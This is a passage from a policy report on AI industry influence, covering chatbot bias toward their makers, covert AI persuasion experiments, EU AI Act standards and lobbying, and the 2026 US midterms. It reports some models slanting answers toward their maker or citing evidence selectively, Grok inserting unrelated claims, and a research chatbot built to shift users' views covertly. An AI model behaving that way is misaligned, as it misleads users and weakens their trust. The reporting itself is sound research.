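The results for the top four are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the other three are indistinguishable from zero. On the five-point grading scale, xAI's figure is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14. A model that was neutral about its maker but harsh on rivals would also score as partial to its maker.

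Some of the requests were about regulation. One story reported that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. When DeepSeek's newest model was asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, its answer was no, because "regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic". The argument is respectable, and nobody could detect a bias from this answer alone. The answer is also not typical, because Finke and Casper picked it for being unusually favourable.

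Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a bias that works like selective sharing. In one scenario, a user with an interesting job is offered a duller, better-paid one at another company and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers in the first case and 6% in the second.

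OpenAI's models showed no such bias in the job test, although Finke and Casper had found a small one. Google's models were slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

None of this shows that a company trained its models to be loyal. Finke and Casper suggest that a model could also pick up favourable views from its maker's own documents, or develop them unprompted. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models given a false identity preferred the company that went with it, so simply telling a model whose product it is may produce some of the favouritism. At all four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least, though they may have been better at recognising a test.

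### Chatbots on AI itself

Chatbots' answers may favour the AI industry as a whole, as well as the chatbots' own makers. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models what to study, what career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the top-five lists, usually in first place. That could be good advice, so the researchers also tested salary estimates, which can be checked. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, with every other detail the same, raised the models' estimates by about 10%, while the real difference between such jobs was under 3%.

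Enthusiasm for AI careers doesn't seem to make models play down AI's dangers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered the same question. The researchers' average was higher, at 16%, because some gave very high figures. These answers from the models would be odd if companies had trained them to reassure people about the worst outcomes.

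The models agreed with one another far more than the experts did. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers gave answers between 0% and 70%. Someone who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude that the question was nearly settled. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. They named failures inside organisations, a category that included companies suppressing internal concerns, in only 1%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written. The question was about extinction, so the answers provide little evidence of how models treat more ordinary harms.

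### Whether a biased assistant changes minds

Even consistently slanted answers may not persuade anyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Users of another version had a single conversation at the end of the eight weeks in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

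The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open argument moved them by 0.36. For support for a payment of $1,500 a month, this meant a shift of about 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion, compared with 21 from the open argument.

Velez and colleagues explain the small effect mainly by a lack of openings to mention basic income. Even after they added prompts to get people talking about the economy, 40% of users never saw a mention of it. But this can't fully explain the small effect, because if all of it came from the other 60%, those users moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Passing remarks therefore seem to persuade people only weakly, even when they see them.

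When a user asks a company's chatbot about AI, the subject has already been raised, and a side test in the same study is closer to that situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that was either favourable to social media or balanced. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

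AI help with writing can have a similar effect. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to agree with it in their paragraph, and more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion. Two later experiments with 2,582 people, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, also found that writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's.

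### Has a platform tilted the debate about technology risk?

Critics of platforms often fail to distinguish three claims: that a platform can tilt a debate, that one has done so on some subject, and that one has done so on technology risk. Experiments on search, feeds and assistants support the first claim, with effects ranging from none to substantial.

There is also good evidence that feeds and chatbots have tilted what people see. X's feed moved some users' politics in 2023. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Finke and Casper also cite an admission by xAI's head of engineering that someone had changed Grok's instructions to exclude sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A tilt need not reflect the owner's wishes, though. An earlier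 study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

There is little evidence about how these systems affect debate on technology risk. The most relevant studies tested chatbots on their makers' scandals, but many of those scandals have little to do with the dangers of AI, and nobody has measured whether the answers changed what users believed. The feed experiments were about party politics. Epstein and Li showed that the order of search results can change people's opinions of AI, but they used rankings they had made up.

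A first check of feeds might take little work. Gauthier and colleagues collected about 268,000 posts from each type of feed, and someone could check whether X's algorithm had moved posts about AI's dangers up or down. But a post can rank low because it is dull. To rule that out, researchers would need the platform's own records for a random sample of users, showing which posts were available, what score each one got and when the weights changed. They could then compare posts about the dangers of the owner's AI products with equally engaging posts about the dangers of a rival's.

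Only the platforms have these records. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so they had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without their knowing. Meta's cooperation gave researchers much better access, but companies can refuse such access. Search results are even harder to study afterwards because they disappear once the user has seen them, so Epstein and Li want permanent monitoring systems to save them.

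Anyone can question a chatbot, which makes outside tests easier, but the answers one tester gets may differ from those other people get. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants answered the same question differently depending on the politics the user had mentioned. Researchers would therefore need a sample of real conversations about AI risk, with names removed, and the instructions the company had given the model at the time. The sample would also show how often people ask chatbots about AI's dangers, which matters because slanted answers can't affect public debate much if hardly anyone asks.

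## How industry views enter standards, codes and laws

A view that people hear at a summit or read in a feed isn't binding until someone writes it into a rule, which often happens in small steps. Someone proposes a term or measure at a meeting, and a drafter copies it into a text. It then becomes the default, and anyone who dislikes it has to persuade the others to change it.

Suppose a committee is deciding how a standard for software that screens job applicants should measure errors. In a test on 1,000 applicants, the software misjudges 36 of the 900 younger ones (4%) and 24 of the 100 older ones (24%). The first draft uses the overall error rate, 6%. A trade union on the committee prefers the rate for the group with the most errors relative to its size, 24%. Because the committee works by consensus, the overall rate stays in unless the other members agree to replace it. If the union had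 written its preferred rate into the first draft, the software companies would have needed the other members' agreement to change it.

Approaches to regulation can spread in the same way. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described how it would manage the dangers of more capable models, and several companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Some of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that such announcements set the agenda for regulation. Under the European Union's code, developers of the largest models are now asked to write a similar safety framework. A framework for managing a model's dangers is based on the assumption that the company will build the model. The rule may well be a good one even so, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

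### Who writes the AI Act's standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act relies much more heavily on self-regulatory tools of this kind than earlier EU rules did. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021.

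Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. In practice, following such a standard can be the only way to show compliance, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that these standards "form part of EU law".

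The letter opened an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group had argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the bodies writing the standards were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Its main figure, reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), was that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

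The committee's own questionnaire, sent out in March 2025, seems to contradict this. According to the European Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Membership may have changed between the two counts, but they could also have classified consultants differently. If a committee of 100 had 45 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 40 others, business would hold 60% of the seats if the consultants were counted as business, but 45% if they were counted as independent. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients, which would help settle how to classify each consultant.

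Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and its list of members gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants also must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026 makes it possible to set out who had what access:

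| Group | Access to the work on AI standards |
|---|---|
| Experts appointed through national standards bodies | Draft the standards and see the working documents |
| Four EU-funded organisations for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment | Send representatives to the committee, some of whom lead groups within it |
| European Commission | Seven officials registered as observers, who advise but do not vote or draft |
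| Other interested people and organisations | Can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry |

Large technology companies do not hold every important position. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

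Taking part is expensive, though. The EU gives the four organisations about €4.2 million a year in total, which has to cover standards on every subject. ETUC receives €366,000 of it. A large AI company can assign several engineers to one committee and treat their time as an ordinary business cost.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people and organisations in a member country can comment during the public enquiry even if they do not belong to their national standards body. But they comment after the experts have chosen the terms and measures, when defaults are hardest to change.

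Changes between drafts are difficult to trace because the minutes and working documents are confidential. The Commission cited copyright and personal data protection as reasons in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It later added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that drafts are not yet part of EU law, so the court's ruling on public access does not cover them.

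The Commission says that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. It also considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management, but decided it was unsuitable because it had a different objective and a different concept of risk. Management standards usually treat risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. If the Commission had accepted the standard, a definition of risk written for managers could have become the default under the Act.

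The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision is good evidence that industry experts do not make the final decision on standards, but it does not show how much of the text they influenced before the Commission reviewed it.

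### Between drafts of the Code of Practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI, the type of model behind ChatGPT, had a more open drafting process. Lawmakers had added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the negotiations and left the rules vague, so the Code of Practice had to supply much of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is also the default way to comply because, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes, developers who refuse must show how else they comply.

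Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code from September 2024, while about 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia gave feedback through plenary sessions and workshops. But the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and more access to the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, saying that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the last stage.

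Some of the companies' objections are on record. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that the Code would "hamper Europe's ability to innovate". Pressure also came from the American government, which wrote to the Commission to object.

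Birhane and colleagues cite an article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris for the claim that each stage diluted the Code until protections for human rights became optional. The experts who chaired the drafting, however, wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had mainly streamlined the structure, clarified and simplified the text, and added essential details. Both accounts could describe the same edit, because moving a risk from a compulsory list to an optional one also simplifies a code.

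A better test would compare each group's requests with the next draft. Suppose companies requested 200 changes and the drafters accepted 60, while civil society groups requested 50 and the drafters accepted 15. Both groups would have had the same 30% acceptance rate, but companies would have changed the text four times as often because they had the staff to write more requests. Even this comparison would overstate influence if the drafters had already planned some of the changes.

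The industry did not get everything it wanted. In July 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, still called the final Code disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Meta refused to sign it.

### "Red tape" and the Digital Omnibus

Companies have also asked for changes to the AI Act itself, often arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues found this argument in 16 of the 100 news articles they studied, more than any other argument for limiting regulation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Other articles warned that a country would fall behind its rivals, that differing rules made it hard to offer AI worldwide, or that lawmakers did not understand the technology.

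An argument can serve a company's interests and still be right. Some rules do delay useful products, and small firms may find it hardest to pay for compliance. But an argument against a rule is misleading if it includes only the rule's burdens and not the harm it prevents. Such arguments can also influence the agenda, because a meeting about how to reduce a law's burden leaves out the question of whether the law is strict enough.

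In July 2025, technology businesses and their customers were pressing the European Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission ruled out a delay for the time being. Less than a year later, the EU agreed to delay part of the Act through the AI provisions of the Digital Omnibus package.

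The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents the changes as "simplification measures" to support companies and says they keep the law's main provisions. This part is now law, so the talks on the package that Ireland was chairing at the time of the Dublin summit in October must have concerned other digital rules.

Mills (2026) sets out the main changes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. High-risk systems in eight categories now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The requirements for the eight categories, including risk management and human oversight, stay the same. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on schedule in August 2026. The new law also restricts some harmful uses, such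 as making intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes this as an expansion of the Act. The new law is therefore far from a complete victory for opponents of regulation.

The unfinished standards probably made the delay easier to pass. Parliament voted about seven weeks before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. If it had rejected the delay, companies would have had to meet the high-risk requirements without the standards meant to explain them. Members who disliked the delay may have disliked that outcome even more. Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model face a similar choice, except that members could also propose amendments.

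Some companies with seats on the standards committee, JTC 21, stood to gain if it finished late. One expert suggested to Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately slowing standards bodies. But no public evidence shows that anyone did so at JTC 21, and there are innocent explanations for the delay. The committee had to turn rules about fundamental rights into tests that engineers can run, and including more groups can slow a process that depends on consensus.

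The language of the Omnibus also does not prove that industry supplied the idea. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) connects it to a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Governments worried about slow growth might have wanted simpler rules without any lobbying. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time.

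### Seventeen experts

Two studies have tried to map industry influence across the whole policy process. For one of them, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly about American policy. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence AI policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

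The researchers did not sample at random but found experts through professional lists, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies. Ten of the interviews were with people from civil society, five with academics or other researchers, and two with congressional staffers, one current and one former. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies had no chance to dispute the descriptions of their conduct.

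The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms, asked whether any were missing, and then asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting was in the table, so some experts may have picked it only because they saw it there. This affects the figure of 15 more than it affects comparisons within the study. Information overload, where companies swamp officials with comments, was in the same table, but experts identified it in only one interview, so they clearly thought agenda-setting was more important.

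Experts can describe methods that leave little public trace. One said companies host workshops for policymakers that frame which AI risks are "salient". Another said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have the best information and can produce the most statistics. These accounts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they don't show how often the methods succeed. Experts who attend the same meetings may also be repeating the same stories.

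Wei and colleagues compared the interviews with public records where they could. Those records show, for example, that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, which supports what the experts said about advocacy. But no comparable register shows who first suggested a topic.

Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured (turned against the public interest by industry influence) at the time. They suggested 14 different goals for regulating AI, so they might have disagreed about which policies would count as captured.

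### One hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead of interviews. They looked for 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to "playing victim", and recorded 249 instances in 100 articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The other 25 came from a set of 100 that researchers had chosen because they dealt with regulation and capture, and had shared in a private discussion forum.

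The choice of articles made a large difference:

| | 25 articles from the researchers' forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting the "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

The forum articles were meant to check that the list of mechanisms worked. A set full of likely examples is suitable for that, but not for estimating how common lobbying is. Readers of the publicity could miss this, because the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coming from around four major AI policy events. In the paper, only the Reuters articles were selected that way.

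Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 options and several possible answers per article, but the 35 articles with no overlap suggest that the categories leave a lot to judgement. Another pair of coders might well have reached a total quite different from 249.

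The study also uses "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. Two of its most common mechanisms are disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without influencing any policymaker. The "red tape" category has a related problem, since it includes the word "simplification", which a government can use for its own reasons.

Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results cannot show whether these mechanisms affected regulation. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what to look for. For example, a researcher studying the Code of Practice could use it to separate private meetings from public campaigns, then check whether the text changed after either.

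### The case for industry drafting

The Commission defends industry's "central" role in the AI standards, mainly because the work requires technical expertise. A usable standard has to specify tests that give the same result whoever runs them, and someone who has built AI systems is more likely to know which tests do. Companies are also the main users of standards. If they can't work out what a rule requires, they may comply badly or spend money on paperwork that protects nobody.

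The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, arguing that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. Criticism of the existing committees comes from within the industry as well as from campaigners against corporate power. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) criticise unequal participation and influence, and warn that the cost of complying with standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI.

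Companies may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the Code of Practice. But signatures are weak evidence that the code is good, because companies would also sign one that required very little of them. Better evidence would be that the signatories now do something burdensome that they did not do before.

The argument from expertise is strongest on technical questions, but the Ombudsman notes in the letter that the AI standards also involve "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. An engineer can explain how to measure a hiring system's errors among older applicants and what it would cost to reduce them. The committee cannot determine from that knowledge how many such errors the applicants should have to tolerate.

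## Whether opinion and policy followed the industry's agenda

How many errors job applicants should have to tolerate and how much danger the public should accept from AI are both political questions. If control of forums gives companies as much power as their critics believe, opinion and policy should have moved towards what the companies want, but the critics disagree about what that is.

### Two opposite accusations

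Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating extreme dangers. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, discusses why the people who profit from AI lead the warnings about human extinction. The first reason it gives is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat demands far less of them than dealing with the harm AI does now.

Such talk may also attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that nobody can check a promise about the distant future, so a company that promises to transform civilisation can keep investors interested for years. In this account, warnings of extinction make huge gambles look like a moral duty and private companies look like the right organisations to manage the danger.

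Critics often add Stigler's point that large companies may welcome rules that small ones cannot afford. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Compliance costs of $50 million would be about 0.3% of that, but half the revenue of a start-up that took in $100 million. The argument fails if the law exempts small firms.

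Other critics accuse companies of playing down the danger to avoid regulation. Their best evidence is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It wants a single federal AI law that would override state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

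Company documents also fit the second accusation better. In *Unmitigated?*, the survey of large companies' public documents, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Companies trying to distract people from discrimination would have acknowledged misalignment more often than discrimination. However, the survey covered only publicly traded companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that talk most about catastrophe.

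Each accusation may therefore be right about different companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network campaigns for binding rules on the leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic. The gift is hard to dismiss as empty talk, although it was only about 0.25% of the company's half-year revenue. Stigler's theory can explain it, since a law that bound every leading laboratory would stop rivals from undercutting a cautious one, but sincere fear would explain it just as well. The theory explains OpenAI's behaviour less well, since its president helped to fund a campaign against strict rules, partly on the ground that regulation entrenches established firms.

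A company can also warn about superintelligence in general while opposing each particular rule. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what a company says about a danger with how it lobbies on bills that address it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

If talk of extinction is a distraction, people who hear more of it should worry less about problems such as bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

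Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

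The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and people who read them still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger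 claim than its results support, but a large distraction effect of this kind looks unlikely.

People can rate both kinds of risk as serious, but a summit has limited time, and time spent on runaway models can't go to rejected job applicants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

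The evidence on institutions is mixed. The Bletchley summit's narrow agenda supports the distraction argument, but the EU's AI Act counts against it because its lawmakers concentrated on present harms, as Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) point out in *The Stories We Govern By*. The American public also remains concerned about present harms. A poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year. Warnings about losing control of AI also became more prominent during that period.

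### The same charge against philanthropists

Some groups outside industry also have money and firm views on which risks matter. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for a lot of AI safety research. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that predictions of AI doom shape the movement's funding and policy priorities. They also complain that leading writers on existential risk want experts to govern AI and neglect wider democratic debate.

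The mechanism would be industrial selection, with a foundation in the role of Holman and Bruner's drug company, funding only researchers who already fear human extinction. This is plausible, but Oldenburg and Papyshev offer weak evidence for it. They take the claim about funding from another scholar, and they compared one text from each of three camps without tracing any grants.

Defenders of this funding reply that attention to catastrophe need not reduce attention to present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support them for individuals. Another reply is that the subject deserves the money. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper answers a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A foundation also has no AI product to sell,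 so it has less to gain from a convenient answer.

These replies answer the charge of self-interest better than that of agenda control, because a donor with excellent motives can still decide which questions researchers work on. Philanthropy and industry also overlap. Gage lists Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers among the donors to Public First's super PACs, and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI among the backers of an allied group.

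### What Americans told pollsters

Companies held most of the speaking slots in Dublin and supplied two-thirds of the people quoted in Barakat's sample of New York Times articles. If this had made Americans relaxed about AI, 2026 polls should show it.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Austin cites two other polls, one for the Wall Street Journal and one by Quinnipiac University. The table sets out their main results:

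| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Wall Street Journal | Immediate federal regulation | 57% in favour |
| Wall Street Journal | A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% in favour |
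| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour |

76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving "too fast". Other polls found that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*) and that most thought AI was bad for society (ABC News, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

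The exact percentages depend on the wording. More people wanted a pause than wanted immediate regulation, which is odd because regulation is usually the milder measure. The question about a pause also covered data centres, which are unpopular for other reasons, and it included a benefit (safeguards) but no drawback. Quinnipiac's question did include a drawback, slower development, but most people think development is too fast, so many may not have seen it as one. A question that mentioned higher prices or an advantage for China might have produced different answers.

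Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres weakened when companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and limit damage to the local environment. Pollsters therefore have some control over the agenda too, since people can answer only the questions they are asked.

Few voters thought AI was the most important issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the one that mattered most to their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Yet in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These figures are compatible because many people who don't name AI themselves will say it matters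 when a pollster asks about it. A politician may lose very few of these voters by ignoring their views on AI.

### The November 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first general elections in which AI groups spent heavily. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly while pro-safety groups "won big". Leading the Future, one of the industry groups, backed the losing Senate candidate in South Carolina, the only race it entered that Hashim considers competitive. Gage counts three competitive races and reports that the group's candidates lost all of them.

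In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First got much of its money from an AI company. By Gage's count, the industry side spent $27.9 million, while super PACs on the pro-safety side spent $44.4 million. So the election was partly a contest between AI companies, and the side that spent less did worse.

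Party explains the results better than AI policy does. The table covers the general-election candidates whom Gage names as having support from the two main networks. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats:

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so most of these candidates might have had the same result without AI money. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

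Two other groups attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, which leaves ten people, and nine of them were Republicans.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to the outcome. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI and technology for the Democrats' victories. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger about data centres. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

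Those ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because the options carried no party labels. Across ten states, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. But someone can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having a view on the dangers of the models it runs.

The industry's money may have had more effect before anyone voted. A super PAC that can spend millions against a lawmaker gives other lawmakers a reason to keep quiet about AI rules, much as U.S. Steel's reputation did in Gary. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after these results, which assumes that members feared them before. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be back in 2028. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's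 groups had already changed tactics before election day in response to a backlash from both parties.

### Federal policy stayed voluntary

*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters already wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. Congress almost unanimously rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump nevertheless acted on an industry priority by issuing an order against state AI laws.

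By the end of 2026, the main federal response to the most advanced models was the White House Accord, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no agency would oversee the new body.

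Opinion and policy therefore differed most clearly at the federal level. When people could vote directly on a data centre, policy almost always followed opinion. This suggests that the main obstacle was turning public opinion into federal policy, and that companies' presence in the news and at conferences had not persuaded the public to do without rules.

### Other reasons for the gap

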